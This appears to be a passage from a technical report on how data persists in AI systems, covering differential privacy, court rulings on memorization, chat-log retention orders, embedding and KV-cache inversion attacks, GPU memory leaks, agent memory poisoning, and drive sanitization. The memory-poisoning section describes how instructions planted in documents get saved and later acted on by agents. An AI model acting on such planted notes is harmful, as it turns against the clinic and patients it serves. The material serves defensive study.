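Removing duplicates and stopping early reduce memorization but don't guarantee any particular limit. Differential privacy does, by restricting how much one record can affect the finished model. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record, and any set *S* of possible trained models,

P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(*M*(*D*′) in *S*) + *δ*

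*D* could be the clinic's 50,000 letters, and *D*′ the same collection without one of them. P is the probability over the random choices made during training, and *e* is about 2.718. *ε* limits how much more likely that one letter can make any result, and *δ* is a very small extra allowance. If *δ* is zero, the likelihood ratio Λ in a membership inference attack cannot exceed *e*^*ε*. This limit is about 2.7 when *ε* is 1, but nearly 3,000 when *ε* is 8, which is a very weak guarantee.

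The training software calculates each letter's effect on the weights separately and shrinks any effect that exceeds a fixed limit. It then adds random noise to the sum of these effects before updating the weights. The limit prevents any single letter from changing the model much, and the noise hides the change that remains.

The noise also hides rare facts that the clinic might want the model to learn, such as a drug interaction mentioned in only three letters. This problem is worst with small datasets, which have fewer examples to outweigh the noise. Calculating each letter's effect separately also takes more computing power or memory. The clinic has to choose this method before it trains, since applying it to a new model doesn't change the old checkpoints.

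The definition of a record matters as much as *ε*. If the clinic protects each letter with *ε* at 1, a patient with ten letters has a combined *ε* of up to 10, and the limit on the ratio rises to about 22,000. The clinic should therefore treat all of a patient's letters as one record, although this requires more noise for the same *ε*. The guarantee doesn't cover anything the original model memorized before the clinic downloaded it, or inferences based on general medical patterns.

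### The legal dispute over what weights contain

Courts and regulators disagree about whether a model's weights contain the texts it was trained on. If they do, anyone who keeps an old model may also be keeping its training data. The main European court rulings so far concern copyright.

In November 2025, the Regional Court Munich I ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. GEMA argued that the company's models had memorized song lyrics and that the chatbot repeated large parts of them word for word in answer to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* explains that the court found the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form and held that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing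 the nine lyrics, both in the model and in its answers, or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026).

German copyright law has a text and data mining exception, which allows works to be copied for analysis. In GEMA v OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court accepted copies made for analysis but not the later memorization of song lyrics, according to Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court recognised that training data is hard to remove from a model but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringements. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court mistook an incidental effect of training for copying and so undermined the purpose of the exception. OpenAI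 appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026).

A week before the Munich decision, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI infringed copyright by bringing its image generator, Stable Diffusion, into the UK. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the judge found the weights stored no copies of Getty's photographs and were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the court held that a model must store an actual copy of a work to be an "infringing copy" under UK law, whereas Getty had argued that the link between the photographs and the weights was enough.

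The two courts reached opposite results partly because they had different facts before them. The Munich court had seen lyrics reproduced in response to simple prompts. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) explains that the London court found, on the evidence, that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained copies of Getty's works. One model can memorize a famous song while another learns only general features from a photograph. Cooper and colleagues' results are a good reason not to apply the London finding to all models.

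Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. According to Tobitt (2025), it argues that an infringing copy need not involve an actual copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing, which was due in November 2026. Even a win for Getty might have limited reach because, as Taylor Wessing (2026) points out, the weights enter the UK only in the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion, while the web version runs on servers abroad.

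The EU's top court may not settle the question soon either. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the Gemini chatbot, a Budapest court asked whether training a model on press articles reproduces them. In November 2026, the EU court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, recommended rejecting the training questions as inadmissible, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He discussed training anyway, but warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

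Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts in copyright cases to look at what people can get out of a model. Under this approach, a model would contain a copy of a work only if the work was easy to extract. They find this unsatisfying as policy but think it is the most likely outcome under current law. Lemley previously represented defendants in several AI copyright cases.

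Data protection authorities have similarly debated whether models store personal data. In a July 2024 discussion paper, the Hamburg data protection authority argued that language models do not. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and turns them into numerical relationships, which no longer refer to an identifiable person. Storing a model would therefore not count as processing personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, although people's prompts and the model's answers could still contain such data.

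The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different approach in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must judge each case individually. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting personal data from it, or obtaining that data through queries, is insignificant, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

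The book experiments fit the Board's approach better. Together, the weights of Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce the Harry Potter book, even though no single weight refers to it. The Hamburg view is more persuasive for text that appeared once in training and that nobody can recover, which probably describes most of a large model's training data.

Personal data can leak in smaller pieces than copyright cases usually consider. If the clinic's model reveals that a named patient has epilepsy, it has disclosed personal data even if it repeats no sentence from the letter. A test that checks only for 50 matching tokens would miss this. Under the Board's test, the clinic would also have to revisit its answer for as long as it keeps the file, because a method that nobody could reasonably use in 2026 may be easy to use a few years later.

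## Data left in logs, agent memories, chips and devices

Even if the clinic's model had memorized none of the letters, copies would exist elsewhere. Each time the assistant answers a question, software may write parts of letters to logs, caches and notes, and the chips and drives that hold these can keep traces of them. A patient's diagnosis is often easier to find in these places than in the model's weights.

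### Logs and backups

A conversation log usually holds plain text. When a receptionist asks for a summary of a referral, the log may record the question, the passages the software retrieved from the index, and the reply. Error reports and monitoring tools may also contain copies. Anyone who can open these records can read them without any special technique.

Backups make a deleted record last longer. Suppose the clinic deletes log entries after 30 days and keeps each nightly backup for 90 days. The backup from an entry's last night still contains it, so the entry can survive for

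30 + 90 = 120 days

If the clinic restores a backup after a fault, entries it had deleted come back. Its engineers therefore need to keep a list of deletions and repeat them after every restoration.

### A court order against deletion

Courts sometimes forbid companies to delete logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), she wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement. Willison (2025) pointed out that the order covered supposedly temporary chats. It also covered answers sent to customers whose own software uses OpenAI's models through its programming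 interface (API).

OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI said a court order required it to keep deleted chats from users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and data from most API customers. The order did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stores those API customers' prompts or answers. OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

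OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required the company to keep data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites. So a user in the United States who deleted a chat in the summer of 2025 could not count on it being gone a year later.

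The news organisations also obtained logs that OpenAI had kept routinely. The company holds tens of billions of them, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In January 2026 a district judge upheld orders to hand over 20 million logs with identifying details removed, and in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs, among other things, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported that the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in early November.

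If the clinic used a hosted model, it could not treat the supplier's 30-day deletion period as a guarantee. An agreement that the supplier stores nothing would protect patients better. Even with names removed, a chat about a rare disease in a small village may identify the patient.

### Recovering text from an index

The clinic's document index represents each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers, or vector, that captures its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a receptionist asks a question, software converts the question into a vector and finds the passages with the closest vectors.

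Many indexes store the original text beside each vector, and a thief who copies one of those can simply read it. Some organisations keep the text themselves and send only the vectors to an outside database company, on the assumption that nobody can read a letter from a list of numbers. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this assumption is wrong for short passages. Their method, Vec2Text, searches for

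the text *x* that maximises cos(*φ*(*x*), *e*)

where *e* is the stolen vector, *φ* is the embedding model, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly.

The attacker trains one model to guess the text from the stolen vector. The attacker then embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen vector, and has another model use the difference to correct the guess, repeating this many times. On 32-token passages from Wikipedia, the first guess was never exactly right, but fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly. Keeping several candidate guesses in each round raised this to 92.0%.

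*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tried the method on newer embedding models with 800 samples of each type of text. The table combines results from both studies.

| Text | Embedding model | Length of each sample | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| Web passages | OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | About 32 tokens | 60.9% |
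| Web passages | OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | About 81 tokens | 8.0% |
| Hospital notes | GTR-base | 32 tokens | 26.0% |
| Health-related prompts | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 60–80 characters | 47.4% |
| Health-related prompts | Mistral's mistral-embed | 60–80 characters | 31.6% |
| General prompts | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 60–80 characters | 24.5% |

The last three rows come from the 2026 study, which used at most five rounds of correction, so they may understate what an attacker could recover with more rounds. Elaasar and Lopes also warn against applying the health figure to medical records. Their samples were health questions, and repetitive wording such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to reconstruct.

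The hospital notes are closer to the clinic's letters. Morris and colleagues took real notes, replaced the removed names with invented ones, cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only those that included a name. They recovered 89% of full names but only 26% of the notes exactly. In one case the attack misspelled a surname but still revealed that an infant was still intubated. An exact match is therefore too strict a test of whether a patient has lost their privacy.

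Longer passages are harder to recover because a vector has a fixed size however much text it represents, and a passage in the clinic's index might have several hundred tokens. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) reproduced the main results of Vec2Text and confirmed that it performs worse as the text gets longer. The paper also reports recovering some passwords, even though they have little meaning for an embedding to capture. A short note containing a name and a diagnosis, or a stray login, is probably more exposed than a two-page letter.

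### What the attacker must know about the index

Vec2Text requires the attacker to know which embedding model made the vectors and to be able to run it on their own text. Training is also slow. Elaasar and Lopes needed about 62 hours on five graphics processors for the OpenAI model. Researchers have since removed most of these obstacles:

- *ALGEN* (2025) needs only a few leaked pairs of text and vector, whereas earlier attacks needed between 100,000 and several million.
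- Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, describe a method that works on any text embedding without training a new model for each one. It recovers the key meaning, not necessarily the wording.
- Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, do not need to know which model made the vectors.

The last of these methods, vec2vec, translates vectors from an unknown model into those of a model that the attacker can use. It trains on vectors that the two models made from different texts. The training rewards a translation if translating back returns the original vector and vectors that were close together stay close together. Jha and colleagues tested it on 8,192 patient records. For one pair of embedding models, the translated vector was closest to the right record every time, but for another pair, only 1% of the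 time. The translations carried enough information to infer things like the topic of an email.

Indexes of scanned pages can reveal even more. Some search systems store about a thousand vectors per page, one for each small patch of the image, in reading order. In *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) trained an image generator to redraw pages from such an index alone. The redrawn pages contained 47% of the original words and 45% of the numbers, capitalised words and acronyms. When Liu and colleagues used each redrawn page to search an index of 19,252 pages, the original was the top result 98.4% of the time.

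### Protecting an index

Owners can make vectors less informative. Morris and colleagues found that a small amount of random noise reduced search quality by about 2% but cut their attack's reconstruction score to 13% of its original level, though the attack did not adapt to the noise. Seputis and Langerak recommend quantization, which stores each number less precisely, as a simpler and more widely applicable defense.

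Some defences fail once the attacker notices them. One proposal multiplies every vector by a secret number, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling all the vectors to the same length. Liu and colleagues shuffled the order of the patches on each page, which cut the share of recovered words to about 8%. They then trained a model to put the patches back in order, and the share of pages they could trace to the original rose from 3.8% to 93.5%. Merging vectors from different parts of the page protected the text about as well, and they did not find a way round it.

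The clinic should give the index the same protection as the letters, and when it deletes a letter it should delete the vectors too.

### Cached computations

To avoid repeating work each time a language model generates a token, the software saves two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has already processed. Engineers call this the KV cache. For a model with the design of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, each token takes up

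2 × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

A 500-token letter takes up about 2 kilobytes as text but about 66 megabytes in the cache. Because caches are so large, services often move them from the processor's memory to other machines or to disk. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) say in *Shadow in the Cache* that services almost always leave caches unencrypted for speed, even when they encrypt the user's connection.

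Luo and colleagues recovered prompts from these caches by guessing them one token at a time. The attacker runs a copy of the model, tries a likely first token and compares the resulting keys and values with the stolen ones. If they match closely, the guess was right, and the attacker moves on to the next token. The attacker uses the model's predictions to choose which tokens to try first.

The best version of this attack reproduced prompts almost perfectly on two Llama models. On a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap with the original text ranged from 0.11 to 0.86 (where 1 is a complete match), depending on which layer's cache the attacker had. The attack needs a copy of the weights, and a model with unrelated weights did not work at all. But the public base model worked against a fine-tuned version, so someone who stole the clinic's cache could use the open-weight model the clinic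 started from.

Attackers can recover long text even after a model has processed it through many layers. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama 3. Luo and colleagues propose a defence that scrambles the cache with secret, reversible operations. With it in place, their own attacks produced only random noise, and processing time rose by less than 1% in most cases.

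Shared caches can also expose prompts to ordinary customers. If two users' prompts begin with the same text, some services reuse the first user's cache for the second. *CachePrune* (2026) explains how an attacker can learn what someone else typed by sending guesses and watching for signs of reuse, such as a faster reply. Luo and colleagues consider this impractical on modern systems, which reuse the cache in blocks of 16 tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁸⁰ possible blocks.

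That figure applies to an attacker who knows nothing about the text. If the clinic's letters follow a template and only the diagnosis varies, an attacker who knows the template may need to try only a few hundred possibilities. Services can prevent this by not sharing caches between customers, but their systems then use more memory and run more slowly.

### Malicious notes in an agent's memory

Some agents keep notes in long-term memory between sessions. A clinic's assistant might note that a patient prefers morning appointments, but it may also save instructions that someone planted in a referral letter.

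*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes retrieval as

*c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

where *M*ₜ₋₁ is the store as the previous session left it, *x*ₜ is the user's new request, and *ρ* is the software that selects relevant notes. The selected notes, *c*ₜ, go into the model's input. Ending a session clears the conversation but not *M*. Deleting the referral letter doesn't clear it either, because the assistant has written its own version of the instruction.

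For an attack through memory to work, the agent has to save the malicious entry, retrieve it for a later request and then act on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) measures these steps separately. The saved entry can be a summary that keeps the harmful meaning without the attacker's words, which makes it hard to find by searching for the original text.

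In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues tested all three steps using documents and web pages that tried to plant a false fact about the user. Assistants saved the false fact up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi K2.6. Assistants that later retrieved it took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of tests. Retrieval depends on what the user asks about, so these figures don't give the chance that any one planted document or page will cause harm. But an entry that stays in memory could be retrieved whenever a related request comes up.

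*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that attacks on agent memory succeeded about 50% of the time on average across two agents, and more often against agents that read and write memory more freely. Defences designed for ordinary prompt injection gave only partial protection. *MemPoison* (2026) found that checks made when an agent saves a note were much less effective against subtler attacks, such as entries that stay dormant until a particular situation arises or that are harmful only in combination.

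Now suppose the clinic retires the assistant and installs a better model. Staff don't want to lose two years of useful notes, so the engineers connect the new model to the old store. The new system then starts with everything in the old system's memory, including anything an attacker planted. The new weights may match their published hash, and the model may pass every test because the engineers probably tested it with an empty store. A more robust model might ignore the planted instruction, but the instruction will appear in the model's own notes, which may make it look more trustworthy than it did in a stranger's letter.

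The clinic could start the new system with an empty store and import only the notes that someone has checked. This is easier if the old assistant recorded where each note came from. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* reports that many agents retrieve memory entries without any check of their origin.

### Volatile and non-volatile storage

Computers have two broad kinds of storage: volatile storage, such as main memory, which needs power to hold data reliably, and non-volatile storage, such as a flash drive or hard disk, which keeps data without power. Data can remain in volatile storage after the computer is switched off, and in non-volatile storage after the owner deletes it.

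Main memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge that leaks away, so the computer refreshes the charges many times a second. When the power goes off, they take seconds to fade, or sometimes minutes if the chip is cooled. In a cold boot attack, someone cools the memory, cuts the power, restarts the machine with their own software and reads what is left. Computers also save the contents of memory to a drive when they hibernate, run short of memory or record a crash.

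Deleting a file from a drive normally removes only the record of where the file is stored. Overwriting the file is unreliable on flash memory, which wears out with repeated writing. To spread the wear, the drive's controller puts new data in a different place and leaves the old data until it reuses the space. It also keeps spare areas that the operating system cannot access. If a clinic overwrites a letter with zeros, the zeros may go to a new location while the letter stays where it was. Reliable removal requires sanitization, which makes the data infeasible to recover.

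### Leftovers in graphics memory

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have their own memory. *CUDA Leaks* (2013) showed that one program could read data that another had left in this memory. The first program wrote known values there and ended. The second requested the same amount of memory, wrote nothing to it and read back everything the first had stored. When it requested a different amount, it recovered only part of the data.

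*Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) explains that an operating system makes sure a new program sees only zeros in main memory it has not yet written to. GPUs managed their own memory and did not guarantee this, so a new program could see data left by an earlier one.

*LeftoverLocals* (2024) found a similar weakness in GPUs that people were using to run language models. Each part of the processor has a small, fast working area called local memory, and affected GPUs did not clear it between programs. Another program on the same machine could read the leftovers and use them to reconstruct a model's replies. An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 such areas of 64 kilobytes each, which gives

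84 × 64 = 5,376 kilobytes, or about 5 megabytes

This is about 1/700 the size of the clinic's compressed model, so a single reading could not capture the weights. But a model uses local memory repeatedly while it generates a reply, and an attacker can read that memory each time. The flaw affected some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination.

The fix is to write zeros to local memory before each GPU program ends. When *LeftoverLocals* came out, not every manufacturer had a full patch, so developers had to add this step to every GPU program that used local memory. The attacker needs to run code on the same GPU, so the clinic can avoid the problem by giving the assistant its own machine, but a customer who rents a share of a GPU depends on the provider to separate users.

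### Models on edge devices

An edge device runs a model near its user rather than in a data centre, as the clinic's bedside device does. Some of these devices use a separate AI chip, called an accelerator, which receives the weights from the main computer. *DeepFreeze* (2021) applied the cold boot method to one of these chips, Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, and recovered a working copy of the model. Encrypting the model file did not help, because the accelerator had to hold the decrypted weights to run the model.

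A recovered model with slightly wrong weights may work almost as well as the original, whereas a few wrong bits make a recovered password useless. An attacker stealing a model can therefore tolerate some decay in the memory. They could also train the damaged model further to repair it.

A manufacturer can build a model's weights into a chip's circuits, which makes the model faster and saves power, but nobody can then use software to delete the model or remove data from it. If the model turns out to have memorized personal data, every chip made with those weights contains that data. The owner can destroy the chip or add a filter around it.

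Copying the weights out of such a circuit would probably require a laboratory that can open the chip and photograph its layers. But anyone with a working chip can ask the model questions, which may be enough to extract memorized text. The clinic could not put its fine-tuned weights into a standard chip of this kind, so it would have to keep any changes in ordinary memory beside the circuit, where the usual deletion methods apply.

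### Second-hand devices

A factory reset can leave data on a device, though people who sell one often assume the reset has erased everything. In 2021, Dennis Giese and Guevara Noubir examined 86 used Amazon Echo Dots, small speakers with a voice assistant, and found that many previous owners had not reset them. Even after a reset, the flash memory could still contain Wi-Fi passwords and the tokens that connected the speaker to its owner's Amazon account, because the memory's controller had moved data without erasing the old copies.

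If someone buys the clinic's old bedside device, its drive might contain the 4-gigabyte model, recent letters, the clinic's Wi-Fi password and the key to the booking system. The buyer could spend months trying to extract this data without anyone noticing, and encryption may not stop them because the device unlocks itself.

Cars and household robots have similar storage, which often holds more personal data, such as travel history, contacts from a paired phone or a map of someone's home. The owner may have no practical way to remove the storage before selling the machine. Some of the data will also be on the manufacturer's servers, and resetting the machine may not delete it there.

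### Access needed for each attack

The table orders these attacks by how much access an attacker needs, from least to most. The order is approximate, because buying a used device takes little skill but depends on the clinic selling one.

| Access needed | What the attacker could do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Send the clinic a document | Plant a note in the assistant's memory | The assistant must save it, retrieve it and act on it |
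| Hold an ordinary account on a shared service | Learn parts of another user's prompt from a shared cache | Guessing long stretches of text exactly |
| Buy a used device | Read letters, passwords, keys and weights | Encryption or thorough erasure |
| Run a program on the same GPU | Read fragments of replies | The GPU must have the flaw |
| Copy logs or backups | Read whole conversations | Getting into the storage |
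| Copy a vector index without its text | Recover names, topics and short passages | Long passages, unknown embedding model |
| Copy a KV cache | Recover prompts | Needs closely related weights |
| Reach a device that is running or has just lost power | Recover weights or keys from memory | Very little time |
| Take a chip apart in a laboratory | Read weights built into the circuit | Cost and specialist equipment |

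The access an attack needs does not indicate how much harm it would do. Planting a note takes the least access, but the attacker may never see any patient data. Stealing a backup takes more and could reveal thousands of conversations at once. The clinic should start with its logs and backups, since they hold the most readable text and it can keep them for less time without changing the model. It should erase the bedside device's drive before the device leaves the building, because it cannot do so after the sale, though it can still cancel the booking key then.

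## Deleting files and removing what a model has learned

When a patient asks a clinic to delete a letter, an engineer can remove the file from its folder, make the drive that held it unreadable, or change the clinic's AI model so that the letter no longer affects its answers. People call all three deletion, but doing one doesn't accomplish the others.

| Action | What it removes | What it can leave behind |
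|---|---|---|
| Delete the file | The folder's record of where the letter is | The letter's data on the drive, other copies, models trained on it |
| Sanitize the drive | Everything on that drive | Copies on other drives, models stored elsewhere |
| Unlearn the letter | Its influence on one model | The letter itself, earlier checkpoints |

### Clear, purge and destroy

The main US reference on sanitization, which makes data infeasible to recover, is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), or SP 800-88 Revision 2, which came out on 26 September 2025. In the draft that NIST released that July, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) define three methods by the effort that each should withstand:

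- **Clear** protects against someone who uses the device's ordinary interface, such as a buyer who plugs in a drive and runs file-recovery software. The owner overwrites all the storage that a user can reach, or resets the device if overwriting isn't possible.
- **Purge** protects against the best laboratory techniques and may leave the medium reusable. It often relies on special commands built into the drive.
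- **Destroy** gives the same protection but leaves the medium unable to store data. Methods include melting and burning.

Clearing is a poor choice for the bedside device because overwriting doesn't reach all of a flash drive's storage. The draft gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage but only 900 that the user can reach. The other 124 gigabytes can also hold user data, enough for 31 copies of the clinic's compressed model. Overwriting the drive again doesn't reach this area either. Some organisations used to overwrite hard drives up to 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because it adds very little protection.

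A factory reset can count as clearing even if it only deletes the records of where files are stored, as long as the user's interface offers no easy way to recover the files. A second-hand smart speaker could therefore meet the definition of "clear" with its previous owner's Wi-Fi password still in the chip.

Physical methods can fail too. Degaussing, which wipes a magnetic disk with a strong magnetic field, doesn't reliably erase flash memory. It may break the device and leave the data intact, which is worse than doing nothing if the clinic takes the broken device as proof that the data is gone. Drilling a hole through a drive leaves the rest readable in a laboratory. The draft advises against shredding or pulverizing media that held anything but the least sensitive data, because storage has become so dense.

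### Sanitization as a programme

The 2014 version of the guidelines helped people decide how to sanitize a particular device. NIST says that Revision 2 focuses on running a sanitization programme across an organisation. Revision 2 removes the details of individual techniques, except cryptographic erase, and instead recommends following IEEE 2883, US National Security Agency (NSA) specifications, or another standard the organisation has approved.

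IEEE 2883 is an engineering standard for sanitizing storage. According to SNIA, a storage industry association, the standard's 2022 edition uses nearly the same three categories and applies each operation to the entire device, including caches. A drive cannot read or write data again until the operation succeeds. Overwriting is mainly for magnetic disks and block erase is for flash, while cryptographic erase works on any drive that encrypts what it stores.

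Under a programme, the clinic would decide how to erase a device before buying it. Some media have no reliable purge command, so the clinic would have to destroy them at the end. The clinic would also decide which method each category of data requires, who does the work and how to track every drive. Chandramouli and Hibbard base the choice of method on how confidential the information is. This protects patients only if the clinic has classed the model's weights as patient data. If the inventory lists them as software, staff may do no more than a quick reset on a drive full of old checkpoints.

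### Cryptographic erase of a 16-gigabyte model

Cryptographic erase makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of its key. The draft guidelines note that it may be the only practical way to purge cloud storage, where customers can't reach the physical drives. For the clinic's fine-tuned model, it could work like this:

1. Before saving the weights, the storage software generates a random 256-bit key, *K*.
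2. It encrypts the weights, *W*, and writes only the result, *C* = *E*ₖ(*W*), which also takes up about 16 gigabytes.
3. It encrypts *K* with a second key, called a wrapping key, and stores the wrapped copy beside the file. A separate key manager holds the wrapping key.
4. Backup software copies *C* and the wrapped *K* once a month. After a year there are 13 encrypted copies, totalling 13 × 16 = 208 gigabytes.
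5. When the clinic retires the model, engineers list every copy of both keys, including the key manager's own backups and any recovery copies that staff hold. They shut down the server, which had *K* in memory, and destroy all the copies.
6. They try to restore the model from a backup and confirm that they can't.

Destroying a 32-byte key takes a fraction of a second and makes all 208 gigabytes unreadable, including backups in a distant vault. But it fails if one usable copy of the key and one encrypted copy of the weights both survive. If a manager has a recovery copy of *K* that was wrapped with a different key, the weights can still be decrypted after the main wrapping key is destroyed.

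Cryptographic erase also fails if even one unencrypted copy of the weights exists. An engineer may have left one on a laptop, and the 4-gigabyte bedside copy is a separate file with its own key, or none. If the clinic turned on encryption only after saving the weights, unencrypted fragments may remain in the drive's spare areas. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against cryptographic erase in that case, or when nobody knows whether the weights were saved before encryption was turned on.

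Small chances of error add up. If a key or an unencrypted copy could survive in eight places, and staff have an independent 99% chance of dealing with each, the chance of missing at least one is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077, or 7.7%

Backing up keys makes cryptographic erase harder, because each backup is another copy to find later. Without a backup, though, the clinic could lose its model if the key manager is faulty. The draft warns against trusting cryptographic erase for a device with backed-up keys unless the owner is very confident about where those keys went. NIST says the final version clarifies when keys managed outside the device are acceptable. A summary by BitRaser, which sells erasure software, says the final version also calls for at least 128-bit security.

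SNIA (2024) describes drives that can encrypt each person's files with a different key, so that the owner can erase one person's data by destroying one key. If the clinic did this for its letters, it could make one patient's letters unreadable in every backup at once. Destroying the key wouldn't affect the model, because it was trained on the decrypted letters.

### The 2026 cryptographic findings

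Cryptographic erase leaves the encrypted file intact, so it works only as long as nobody can break the encryption. Several AI discoveries in 2026 made it seem less certain that encryption will hold. Whether they matter to the clinic depends on which kind of encryption they affect.

A data cipher, such as AES, encrypts the weights with a secret key. Key exchange uses a public key and a matching private key to pass a secret key between machines. RSA and ML-KEM, a newer standard meant to resist quantum computers, can both do this. An archive may use AES throughout, or use AES for the weights and a public-key system to wrap *K*.

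The finding most relevant to the data cipher came in July. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview improved the best-known attack on a weakened version of AES-128, which uses 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. The attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts, which are inputs that the attacker selects and has encrypted under the target key. The clinic's weight file contains only about 2³⁰ blocks of AES data, and once the key is gone, nobody can encrypt anything else with it. The result therefore gives no reason to think someone could read the clinic's archive.

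In November, Anthropic published an attack on some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of cryptographers, found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest version of ML-KEM. Older attacks need fewer operations, and even those are far beyond practical reach. CIRG expects the new attack to improve, but the attack applies to public-key systems, not to the ciphers that encrypt the data itself. NIST (2026) said it remains confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to move to them faster.

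A US government warning on 2 December is harder to interpret. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that AI companies had told officials about discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies didn't name the systems and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also said adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

That matters most for an archive that wraps *K* with a public-key system. If someone steals a backup containing the weights and the wrapped key, a future break of the public-key system could reveal *K* even if the clinic later destroys its private key. RSA is a particular concern because a large enough quantum computer could break it. The clinic can avoid this by also wrapping *K* with AES. A 256-bit key is a sensible choice, since quantum search could roughly halve a key's effective length.

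Patient records can stay sensitive for decades, so the clinic should also purge or destroy any drive it can physically reach. It can use cryptographic erase first to protect the data while the drive awaits disposal.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

The clinic can't destroy the weights if it wants to keep using the assistant. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if its developer had never trained it on the chosen data.

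Let *M* be the training method, *D* the clinic's 50,000 letters, and *F* the letters it wants the model to forget. *U* is the unlearning procedure, which starts from the trained model. Unlearning is exact if, for every set *S* of possible models,

P(*U*(*M*(*D*), *D*, *F*) in *S*) = P(*M*(*D* without *F*) in *S*)

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the letters, so two runs on the same data can produce different weights. The definition therefore requires unlearning to produce each possible model with exactly the same probability as training without the letters would.

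Approximate unlearning allows some difference between the two sides:

P(*U*(*M*(*D*), *D*, *F*) in *S*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(*M*(*D* without *F*) in *S*) + *δ*

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. This definition resembles that of differential privacy, but it compares an unlearned model with one trained without the letters. If *ε* and *δ* are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

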